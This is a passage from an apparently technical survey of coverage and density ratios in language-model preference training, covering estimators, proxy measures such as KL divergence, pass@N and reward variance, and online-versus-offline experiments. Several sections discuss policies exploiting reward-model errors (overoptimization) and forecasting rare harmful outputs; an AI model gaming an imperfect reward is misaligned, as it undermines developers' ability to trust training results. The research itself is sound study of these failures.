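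This is importance sampling, so it converges slowly when the penalty is weak. In the earlier example with rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, a sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of missing the rare one. If it does, the true gain of 0.0074 is estimated as about 0.0055 when β = 0.1, and the true gain of 0.108 is estimated as about 0.009 when β = 0.01.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried the estimator on two tasks. For summarizing Reddit posts, they used a version of Pythia-1B fine-tuned on summaries, with a reward model of the same size. For safe answers to harmful prompts, they used a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model called Zephyr-7B and a reward model built on it. They drew 10,000 responses per prompt and varied β from 0.01 to 10. About 1,000 responses were usually enough, but convergence was slower at small β. With 10 or 100 responses, the estimated frontier was too low and stopped too early.

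They compared the frontier with best-of-N for N up to 10,000 and with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO (which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt). For each algorithm, they tried 13 settings on the safety task and 15 on summarization. The table gives the largest gains within the frontier's KL range.

| | Safety | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
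| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

The best PPO run on summarization was too noisy for the main comparison, which used another that reached 0.187. Best-of-N stayed close to the estimated limit at every KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO fell well short of it.

The agreement with best-of-N is more informative at smaller N than at the high-KL end, where it largely follows from the estimation method. With 10,000 responses, the KL estimate cannot exceed ln 10,000, or 9.21, and the safety frontier ends at 9.14. At that point almost all the weight for a typical prompt is on its highest-scoring response, so the estimated limit is essentially the best-of-10,000 result. The true limit could be higher, because the optimal policy may concentrate on responses too rare to appear in the sample.

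Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute the shortfall of PPO and GRPO to a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. Another possible cause is that the frontier allows a separate optimum for each prompt, whereas a trained model must handle every prompt with one set of weights. If no set of weights comes close to all those optima, realizability fails and a better algorithm would not close the gap. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

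All the rewards in the table are scores from a reward model. People did not judge any of the responses, so a response near the limit may be one that the reward model overrates. The covariance formula allows r′ to be the true reward r*, but a developer would need to know r* on the sampled responses to use the formula that way.

The paper also bounds how much true reward a developer loses by optimizing r̂ instead of r*. The bound is the product of the reward error under π_ref, the standard deviation of r*, and a factor that can be as large as exp(2B/β)/β for rewards between −B and B. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 4.9 billion.

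The same samples could also be used to estimate a coverage coefficient, n · Σ pᵢ², which the paper doesn't report. This would be the coefficient for the policy that is optimal under the reward model rather than under r*. The estimate can't exceed n, so 10,000 responses would give at most 10,000 even if the true coefficient were a million.

### Inferring coverage from a policy's value

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, study developers who collect new comparisons during training and can choose which policy writes the responses. They want data that cover π*, the best policy for the true penalized objective J_β. The relevant coverage coefficient is therefore the average of π*/π under π*, where π is the policy that writes the data. Their lemma bounds it by the amount π falls short of the optimum:

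coverage of π* by π ≤ 1 + κ · (J_β(π*) − J_β(π))/β

The proof relates both the shortfall J_β(π*) − J_β(π) and the coverage coefficient to the KL divergence of π from π*. The shortfall equals β times this divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the log density ratio of π* to π_ref is at most R/β in absolute value. The lemma applies only to policies π that also meet this limit, so π*/π never exceeds x = exp(2R/β). Given this bound, the coverage coefficient minus 1 is at most κ times the KL divergence, where κ = (x − 1)²/(x − 1 − ln x).

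For R = 1 and β = 1, κ is 9.3, and a policy within 0.1 of the optimum has a coverage coefficient of at most 1.93. For β = 0.1, κ is about 485 million, and the upper bound on the coverage coefficient is about 49 million even for a policy within 0.01 of the optimum.

That huge number isn't just slack in the proof. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and π* produces the good response 10% of the time. A policy that gives the good response the lowest probability the lemma allows is only about 0.01 below the optimum, but its coverage coefficient is about 44 million.

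The lemma is more useful for choosing between policies. J_β(π*) is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the highest value has the lowest bound, and a developer can identify that candidate without knowing π*. But the value still depends on r* and is hard to estimate. Huang, Li and colleagues therefore used win rates against the policy in training instead, and tested this by training T5 language models to summarize text.

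A win rate needs only comparisons between the two policies' responses. It leaves out the KL penalty, and a nearly even win rate is weak evidence about coverage. In the example with 44 million, π* would win only 52% of comparisons against the other policy. Ranking candidates by value also ranks the upper bounds on their coverage coefficients, but the order of the coefficients may differ.

### Coverage in a reward model's features

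In Zhu and colleagues' linear theory, a developer can compute much of the coverage factor from features of the responses. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, apply a similar formula to a trained network. A reward model usually ends with a linear layer, which multiplies an embedding e (a long vector that represents the prompt and response) by learned weights. They define the uncertainty of a response's score as

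U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = λI + Σ e eᵀ

The sum runs over both responses in every training pair, λ is a small constant that makes M invertible, and b depends on the dataset and the confidence level. U is small when the response's embedding resembles many in the training data. Once the developer has inverted M, calculating U for a new response takes little compute.

A theorem in the paper states that, with high probability, the reward model's error on a response is at most U plus a constant. The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and a technical condition on how training examples influence one another. Zhang and colleagues drop the constant because it is the same for every response. That is reasonable for ranking responses by uncertainty, but U alone does not bound the error.

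Steier recommends that developers estimate coverage proxies before deployment, including ridge leverage scores, which have the same form as eᵀ M⁻¹ e. He also warns that applying linear guarantees to arbitrary deep-network features violates realizability and can give misleading confidence.

Another weakness of the formula is that M uses each response's embedding separately. Zhu and colleagues' matrix uses the difference between the two responses in a pair, because a comparison gives information only about that difference. Suppose one feature is 1 for refusals and 0 for other answers, and people compared 2,500 pairs in which both responses were refusals and 2,500 in which neither was. The feature never differs within a pair, so the labels contain no information about its weight, but M still includes 5,000 responses with the feature. With λ = 1 and this feature considered alone, the formula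 gives an uncertainty of 0.014b, whereas one based on differences would give b, about 70 times as much.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe how such datasets can arise, for example when developers generate helpful answers and refusals separately and collect comparisons only within each group. Adding any constant to all the rewards in one group then leaves the training loss unchanged. They conclude that reward modeling needs a new approach that records how strongly people prefer a response, but in this example, comparisons between the groups would fix the problem.

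Zhang and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimate U in a setting where they knew the reward error. A reward model based on LLaMA-13B stood in for human judgment and labeled the data for a smaller one based on LLaMA-7B. They trained a policy against the smaller model with PPO, on one dialogue dataset and one summarization dataset, and recorded its responses every ten steps. U generally grew as the gap between the two models' scores grew. Disagreement within an ensemble of three 3B reward models, another measure of uncertainty, tracked the gap less well, especially on summarization.

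This is evidence that a developer can use U to detect when training has moved into a region where the reward model is unreliable. It is weaker evidence that U identifies which responses are wrong at a given step, because U and the gap both tended to rise during training. The test also used a simulated judge from the same model family as the smaller reward model, so the two may share features that human judgments lack.

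### Checking an assumption of a sampling method

Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, checked a coverage assumption directly on LLaDA-8B, a language model that starts with masked text and fills it in over a series of steps. Without retraining the model, their method samples from an approximation to the policy that maximizes the penalized objective. At each step it proposes a next state and accepts it with probability exp(v − B), capped at 1, where v is a network's estimate of the reward to come and B is a baseline that depends on the current state. If v often exceeds B, the cap distorts the result.

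"Coverage" here means that B is high enough, and does not involve density ratios. The checked version requires that, from most states, at least half of the proposals have v at or below B. A developer can test this because v, B and the proposals are all available.

The test used a single prompt, which asked for a three-sentence story whose sentences began with the letters "A", "B" and "C". Madhow and colleagues generated 50 stories and drew 20 proposals from every intermediate state. A state failed if the quantity B was high enough for fewer than 10 of its proposals. At each of five steps, one state in 50 failed, and no others did. The failure rates add up to 0.10, which is what imperfect coverage adds to their bound on sampling error. With only 50 stories, the standard error of this sum is about 0.04 if five different stories caused the failures and about 0.10 if one story caused them all.

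The complete bound is nevertheless vacuous at these settings. It limits the total variation distance between the method's output and its target, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event and so can't exceed 1. The bound's other term adds at least 0.8 per step, and generation took at least 19 steps, so the bound is far above 1. The samples look much better than the bound suggests. On the same prompt, with a setting that allows more approximation, the method earned an average reward of 0.885, compared with 0.863 for exact sampling from the same target.

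### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Rare-output estimates have a more direct connection to density ratios. For any set A of responses, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

C(π) ≥ π(A)²/π_ref(A)

A fivefold error in the estimate of π_ref(A) changes this lower bound fivefold. The inequality gives no upper bound, because another set of responses may have a much higher ratio.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random text from eight simple distributions, such as strings of Spanish tokens, and each estimator had to estimate the probability that a model's top choice for the next token was a particular target. They ran 2³² samples (about 4.3 billion) to find the true probabilities, and selected targets with probabilities between one in 100,000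 and one in a billion. Each estimator could call the model about 2¹⁶ times (65,536), too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these targets even once.

Some estimators used importance sampling, sampling more of the inputs likely to produce the target. Others fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extrapolated into its tail. On the four-layer model, the root-mean-square error was equivalent to a factor of about 5 for the best importance sampler, about 9 for the better extrapolation method, and 14 for always guessing the same probability.

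These error figures are somewhat optimistic because, before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton adjusted its outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. A developer usually wouldn't have those probabilities. The best method's error also ranged from a factor of less than 3 to a factor of more than 10 across the eight distributions.

Importance sampling also requires finding examples of the event. Wu and Hilton point out that finding them is infeasible for a model that computes a cryptographic hash, even though the probability of any given output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Extrapolation avoids the search but relies on assumptions about the tail. The better of their extrapolation methods stopped improving when they gave it many more samples. They attribute this to the method's poor assumption that two parts of the activations are independent.

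*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a 2026 follow-up, covers the same range of probabilities. Its estimator splits a rare event into a series of more common stages and multiplies their conditional probabilities.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates something closer to π_ref(A): the probability that a model's response to a given prompt shows a certain behavior. It aims to predict the highest such probability among many thousands of prompts from measurements on a few hundred. The method takes the ten highest probabilities in the small set and fits a power law for how −ln p falls as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 1 in 1,000 has 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Then −ln p falls by a fifth for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, and the forecast for the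 top 1 in 100,000 is about 0.0008.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for between 10,000 and 90,000 prompts. In most tests, the behavior was a specific harmful sentence or keyword, whose probability they could compute directly from the model.

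The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time. On average they were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a distribution to all the prompts. If the 72% and the average of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues note that relying on ten prompts makes the result sensitive to which prompts are in the evaluation set.

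*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly uses measured risks to forecast the chance that some unseen prompt's risk exceeds a given threshold. Its dataset contained 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, with 30% of the data used for measurement and 70% used to test the forecast. If paraphrases of the same query appeared in both portions, the test was easier than forecasting risk on new topics.

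These forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the measured ones and that the model does not change. Preference training changes the model, so a developer would have to repeat the measurements after training to learn how far the model's probabilities had moved.

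## Proxy measures and how well they track outcomes

Developers who can't estimate a coverage constant often track a simpler quantity that should change with it. Some of these proxies predict training results well in published experiments. But most can look good even when coverage is poor or the reward model is wrong, and several indicate problems that don't exist.

### KL divergence from the reference policy

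KL divergence is a proxy that is easy to estimate, because a developer can use responses the policy already writes during training. But it averages only over those responses, so it can stay small even when the policy has stopped writing good ones. Suppose π_ref gives the best response 1% of the time, and training removes that response and scales up the others proportionally. The KL divergence is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, although best-of-N can no longer find the best response at any N.

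Reporting KL per token can also make a large total look small. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) uses a standard estimator that divides by response length. In the earlier two-option example, a KL of 0.005 per token added up to 10 over 2,000 tokens.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether a KL penalty preserves useful responses. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In a single run, a KL penalty raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 68.4% to 70.3%, but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 25.0% to 23.8%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a penalty with a much smaller coefficient. Single-attempt accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, but success within 128 attempts was much lower.

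Two policies with the same KL divergence from the initial model can differ in quality, because KL divergence doesn't measure how good the changes are. In the experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025), policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence.

### What pass@N measures

Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N responses is correct. Measuring it requires a checker, such as a known answer or a set of tests for a program. If π_ref answers a prompt correctly with probability p, pass@N for that prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A benchmark score averages this over prompts. To estimate pass@N for a prompt, a developer draws n responses, counts the correct ones, and calculates the chance that N of the n chosen at random would include at least one correct response. For example, one correct response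 among 256 gives an estimated pass@64 of 64/256, or 25%.

If π* is π_ref conditioned on a correct response, its density ratio to π_ref is 1/p on every correct response, where p is the probability that π_ref responds correctly. Its coverage coefficient is therefore exactly 1/p. More selective comparators can have far larger coefficients.

For example, suppose π_ref answers a question correctly 10% of the time, but gives a correct answer with a clear explanation only once in 10 million responses. Pass@64 is 99.9%. Let the true reward be 1 for a correct answer with a clear explanation, 0.6 for any other correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a root-mean-square reward error of 0.01, the template √(coverage × squared reward error) gives these values:

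| Comparator | Expected reward | Coverage coefficient | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives any correct answer, in π_ref's proportions | 0.6 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Always gives a correct answer with a clear explanation | 1 | 10 million | 32 |

The second bound is vacuous. Pass@64 would be the same if clear explanations were common, so it provides no information about the remaining 0.4 of reward.

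The coverage coefficient can mislead too. For example, π_ref might answer 99 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly half the time and the last one correctly once in a million attempts. Pass@100 is then 99%. The coverage coefficient of the policy that gives only correct answers, averaged over questions, is about 10,000, and the template gives a bound of 1. But always failing the last question loses only 1% of the available reward, so pass@100 is the better guide here.

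### Predicting the results of training

The strongest evidence that pass@N predicts training results comes from Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They fine-tuned two models on worked solutions in many ways, then applied reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. The table shows rank correlations with final single-attempt accuracy, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

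| What varied during fine-tuning | Model | Predicting from pass@1 | Predicting from pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes over them | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes over them | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Pass@64 predicted the final score itself less reliably. When the number of examples and passes varied, it explained 57% of the variation among Mistral models left out of the fit, with a standard error of 32 percentage points. Kang and colleagues excluded Qwen3 models from this comparison because those models' final accuracy hardly depended on how they were fine-tuned. The correlations therefore describe cases where the way a model was fine-tuned affected its final accuracy.

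*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar relationship. Pretraining checkpoints with higher pass@N before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@N after it. But both measurements used the same test questions, so some correlation would appear even if training changed nothing.

Many preference-learning tasks have no checker. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) proposes a different score for such tasks. The score's ranking of three models roughly matched their ranking after training on health questions graded with rubrics. This is weak evidence, since a random guess would order three models correctly one time in six.

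### Whether training can go beyond the base model

Yue and colleagues argue that the base model's pass@N at large N is effectively a ceiling for current reinforcement learning methods. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 hard questions and found that the base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24.

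Later experiments found smaller average losses. In Zhou's main comparison, training raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1% and lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about as large as the variation between training runs. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models and found that pass@256 fell by an average of 0.5 points. Losses on particular problems can still be large. Zhou found that pass@256 fell by 39 points on problems where the base model succeeded in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts.

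Zhou attributes this to how rarely training samples correct answers to such problems. If all the responses in a GRPO group fail, their rewards are equal and the problem contributes no learning signal. At a success rate of 1%, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the shared weights, which can make correct answers even rarer.

Bansal and colleagues dispute the idea that reinforcement learning only makes existing answers more likely. They found that applying it directly to pretraining checkpoints raised pass@32, whereas applying it after supervised fine-tuning slightly lowered pass@32. The order of training matters, but a higher pass@32 doesn't require new abilities. For one early checkpoint, average accuracy rose from about 2% to 18%. If accuracy rose from 2% to 18% on every problem, pass@32 would rise from 48% to 99.8%, even though the model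 could already solve every problem occasionally before reinforcement learning.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger counterexample. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, and the base model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Rewarding only complete solutions failed. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to the all-or-nothing reward. After the switch, success stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

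Zero successes in 12,800 attempts is compatible with an average success rate of up to about 0.02%, so the result doesn't prove that the base model couldn't produce the solutions. But a developer who relied on pass@128 would have wrongly ruled the task out. Cai and colleagues also got past the apparent ceiling by adding information. They fine-tuned models on a few teacher-written solutions to problems near the limit of each model's ability, then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points above the base models'.

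These results are consistent if pass@N mainly indicates what a model can learn from its own complete successes. A model can also learn from partial credit and teacher solutions. A reward model trained on preferences can give partial credit, so a low pass@N is weaker evidence that preference learning will fail. A high pass@N doesn't guarantee success, since in the earlier REINFORCE example training reduced the probability of a best response that started at one in six.

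### Likelihood of the preference data

A developer can measure the starting model's perplexity on the responses in a preference dataset, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Low perplexity means that the responses are typical of the model. High perplexity can reveal that the dataset came from a very different source, but perplexity doesn't show whether the data include the responses that a good policy would give.

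Kang and colleagues tested a related measure, the fine-tuned model's loss on held-out worked solutions. When only the number of training examples and passes over them varied, the loss had a rank correlation with final accuracy of 0.94 for Llama and 0.90 for Mistral. This loss can't be used to rank different datasets, because some are inherently harder to predict. Data that resemble the model's own output can also be a poor choice. Training on the shortest solutions, which were closer to what the model already wrote, improved accuracy faster during fine-tuning than training on random ones, but led to lower accuracy after reinforcement learning.

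Averaging over tokens also hides rare but decisive steps. In an otherwise typical 1,000-token response, a single token with a probability of one in a million makes the response a million times less likely but raises its perplexity by only about 1.4%. This weakens one argument by Yue and colleagues, who found that the trained model's responses to two competition problems had low perplexity under the base model and inferred that the base model was likely to produce them. The responses could have low perplexity and still depend on a step that the base model almost never takes.

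### Effective sample size

Effective sample size measures how useful responses from π_ref are for evaluating another policy π. With the importance-sampling weights w = π/π_ref,

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals n when all n weights are equal, and 1 when a single response has all the weight. As n grows, its ratio to n approaches 1/C(π), so it estimates the coverage coefficient in another form. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of density ratios across the sciences, group it with concentrability as a measure of overlap. The argument for this proxy is based on the mathematical identity rather than on evidence that it predicts how well trained language models turn out.

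A high effective sample size can still be misleading. In Chatterjee and Diaconis's earlier example, all the weights are equal until a rare outcome is sampled, so until then the effective sample size is n, its maximum, even though overlap is poor. If developers check coverage proxies before deployment, as Steier recommends, a very low effective sample size is a good reason to stop, but a high one is not enough reason to proceed.

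### Disagreement among reward models

Developers can train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and treat the standard deviation of their scores as a measure of uncertainty. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, disagreement among three reward models tracked reward error less well than a formula based on embeddings.

Disagreement among reward models cannot reveal an error that they all share. If the labelers favored long answers, five reward models might all score a padded answer between 0.79 and 0.81 when its true reward is 0.5. The standard deviation of their scores would be at most 0.01, but each model's error would be about 0.3.

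Disagreement between reward models can also be large when the models imply the same preferences. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward, so one model can score every response to a prompt 1 point higher than another without changing any preference. Measuring disagreement about the difference between two responses' scores, rather than about each score, avoids this false alarm.

### Reward variance

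Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores over a policy's responses to a prompt. A developer can estimate it before training by sampling from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning uses the differences between those scores, so nearly equal scores provide only a weak training signal. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to variance^(−1/3), with other factors fixed, so reducing the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum time tenfold.

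A reward model can rank every response correctly and still give scores with low variance. For example, suppose response C is the best, B is second and A is the worst. The policy gives A and B a probability of almost one half each, and C a probability of one in a billion. Scores of 0.50 for A, 0.51 for B and 1 for C rank them perfectly but have a variance of 0.000025. Scores of 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C put B and C in the wrong order but have a variance of 0.25. The theorem's minimum training time is about 22 times longer with the accurate scores, although training on the less accurate scores would never lead the policy to C.

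To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model as the true reward and trained Pythia-2.8B with several other reward models, whose rewards they scaled to be comparable. One of these ranked every pair correctly but had a reward variance of 0.111. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models whose variances were between 0.314 and 0.630. In the first couple of epochs, training with one of the less accurate models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did.

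After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy correlated at −0.40. The average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the negative one is partly due to a perfectly accurate model whose reward variance the experimenters had deliberately reduced.

High variance in a reward model's scores can come from errors as well as from real differences in quality. Among four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in its own score. It was inaccurate, so those gains did not lead to higher true reward. Low variance does not hurt best-of-N, which depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses.

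### Similarity between preferred and rejected responses

DPO increases the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, but both can fall while the gap grows. The lost probability then goes to other responses, as in Song and colleagues' three-response example. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that these can include responses that mean the opposite of the preferred one. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and raised the probability of "Yes".

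Their analysis suggests that such falls are larger when a model represents the two responses similarly. They measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ − ‖S⁺‖²

S⁺ is the sum of the model's final hidden vectors as it predicts each token of the preferred response, and S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. Computing the scores takes one pass through the dataset and no training.

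Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a preference dataset by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more the log-probability of preferred responses fell, as predicted. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only their last hidden vectors predicted these drops.

The score also helped in safety training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the training pairs, both responses were refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall, and keeping up to 15% gave similar results.

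Without that adjustment, CHES partly measures length. If every hidden vector were the same unit vector, a pair with a preferred response of m tokens and a rejected one of n tokens would score m(n − m). A 100-token preferred response paired with a 150-token rejected one would score 5,000, and swapping them would give −7,500, whatever the responses meant. The score also doesn't show which responses will gain the lost probability, which matters because a drop in the probability of "No" is harmless if "no" gains it but not if "Yes" does.

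The proxies differ in what they stand for and in the errors they permit:

| Measure | What it stands for | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from π_ref | Average change on responses the trained policy still writes | Too reassuring about rare responses with huge density ratios and good responses that have disappeared; too alarming about harmless rewording |
| Pass@N | Chance of finding a correct answer in N attempts | Too optimistic when correct answers differ in quality; too pessimistic when training can use partial credit or a teacher |
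| Likelihood of the preference data | How typical the responses are of the starting model, token by token | Too optimistic when a response depends on one very unlikely step |
| Effective sample size | Overlap between π_ref and the policy under evaluation | Too optimistic when the sample misses rare responses with large weights |
| Disagreement among reward models | Uncertainty from limited data and random training differences | Too optimistic about shared errors; too pessimistic when scores differ only by a constant |
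| Reward variance | How quickly reinforcement learning can raise reward at first | Too optimistic when the reward model is inaccurate; too pessimistic for best-of-N |
| CHES score | Risk that DPO lowers the probability of preferred responses | Too pessimistic when the probability moves to equally good responses; without length adjustment, too high for long rejected responses and too low for long preferred ones |

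## Experiments comparing online and offline training

In online training, the model writes new responses as it learns, while offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons. Coverage theory favors online training because DPO's guarantee requires π_ref to cover every policy, while RLHF's requires less coverage. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the weakness of offline training less formally, as supervision limited to the comparisons developers happened to collect.

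Online training often involves no new human judgments. A reward model trained on the original comparisons labels the new responses, so the labels add no information about what people want. It is therefore not obvious why online training should do better than offline training.

### The gap on four datasets

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind measured the difference using four datasets of comparisons, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They used a preference model with 11 billion parameters, instead of people, to relabel the datasets and evaluate the results. Most of the policies had 770 million parameters, so the results come from models far smaller than current ones.

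Both kinds of training minimized the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between two responses' log density ratios towards a fixed target. Offline training took its pairs from the dataset, while online training sampled them from the current policy. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, online training generally had the higher win rate. Its best win rate was also higher on all four datasets, though the margin was smaller on chat and harmlessness. If anything, the comparison favored offline training, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for it and only one for online training.

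### Replaying the online data

Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations, the first being that online training covers more varied responses. They saved everything the online run had generated, 4,000 batches of 32 pairs, and used it as an offline dataset. Training on this dataset in its original order reproduced the online run. In random order, the policy trained on the same prompts, responses and labels, but overall it did little better than with the original dataset. They concluded that data coverage alone does not convincingly explain the gap.

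There were three exceptions. On the chat dataset, shuffled data came much closer to matching online training. Shuffled data also roughly matched online training when IPO was replaced with a loss that only trains the policy to imitate the winning response in each pair. The difference between shuffled and online training shrank on two of three tasks as the policies grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. That trend could matter for today's larger models, but it is based on only three model sizes.

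A little shuffling did no harm, so the data need not come from exactly the current policy. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats the update interval as a setting developers can vary. The model that writes the responses receives the latest parameters every s training steps, and s = 1 is fully online.

The other four explanations also had problems:

| Explanation | Test | Result |
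|---|---|---|
| The offline responses are of poor quality | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Win rate rose only slightly above the starting policy's |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Compare classification accuracy with win rate | Offline policies classified the original pairs better than online ones did but wrote worse responses |
| The loss compares winners with losers | Train only on winners | The gap remained, except on chat |
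| The policies are too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly |

Including responses from the starting policy did help. Pairs with one response from the starting policy and one from the online policy after 800 steps worked better than pairs from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 steps. The original dataset, whose responses had been used to fine-tune the starting policy, was also hard to beat. Tang and colleagues suggest that such data resemble the first stage of online training and so allow at least one solid step of improvement.

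### Two meanings of coverage

Tang and colleagues treat two datasets as having the same coverage if they contain the same prompts, responses and labels. Song and colleagues, who proposed coverage as the explanation for the gap, define it by the density ratio between a policy and the distribution that produced the data. The shuffling experiment tests coverage more directly in Tang and colleagues' sense than in Song and colleagues'.

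The shuffled data came from an average of the policies at all 4,000 steps. The final policy's density ratio to that average cannot exceed 4,000, and is at most about 10 if the policy barely changed over the last tenth of training. The shuffled data therefore covered at least one good policy fairly well, but they did not cover every policy. Song and colleagues prove that both DPO and IPO need coverage of every policy for a guarantee, so the poor results with shuffled data are compatible with their theorem.

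The theorem doesn't predict that order matters. It concerns any policy that fits the data to a given accuracy, and shuffling the data doesn't change which policies fit it that well. One plausible reason is that online training can correct its own mistakes. If an update raises the probability of a bad response, the policy soon generates that response and the preference model can rate it poorly. In shuffled data, the pair that would correct the mistake may have come up long before it.

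Tang and colleagues reject coverage in one sense, but their explanation for the failure of the high-quality data relies on another, closer to Song and colleagues' meaning. Based on existing theory, they expected IPO to improve on the policy that generated the data. It didn't, and they suspect this is because the theory assumes that the policy covers every possible response, when in practice it covers only a small fraction of them.

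### The hybrid method as a new prediction

Tang and colleagues reported the gap between online and offline training in May 2024, and Song and colleagues cited it in June as something to explain. Because Song and colleagues already knew the result, their theorem's agreement with it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

Song and colleagues tested a new prediction with their hybrid method, HyPO. If DPO does badly because nothing limits its KL divergence on responses outside the dataset, then adding a KL penalty on the model's own samples should help. These samples need no labels, so any improvement can't come from extra information about preferences. The team trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, with three runs per method and GPT-4 as the judge. Standard deviations across runs are in parentheses.

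| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.17% (2.5) | 44.90 (1.29) |
| 1.4 billion parameters | Hybrid | 46.44% (2.39) | 27.07 (2.34) |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.39% (0.4) | 68.95 (3.08) |
| 2.8 billion parameters | Hybrid | 50.50% (1.89) | 48.98 (4.23) |

The improvement in win rate is about two standard errors for the smaller model and more than five for the larger one, though three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard error. The lower KL divergence is weak evidence, since the hybrid method penalizes it directly. The higher win rates are better evidence, but any theory in which DPO drifts too far from π_ref would predict them.

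The hybrid method still had a lower win rate than PPO, so controlling KL divergence did not close the whole gap. Results on general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct were mixed. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison with another model's answers, the hybrid method had a length-adjusted win rate of 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the original model scored 8.10, the hybrid method 8.09 and DPO 7.75.

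### A rival account: checking is easier than writing

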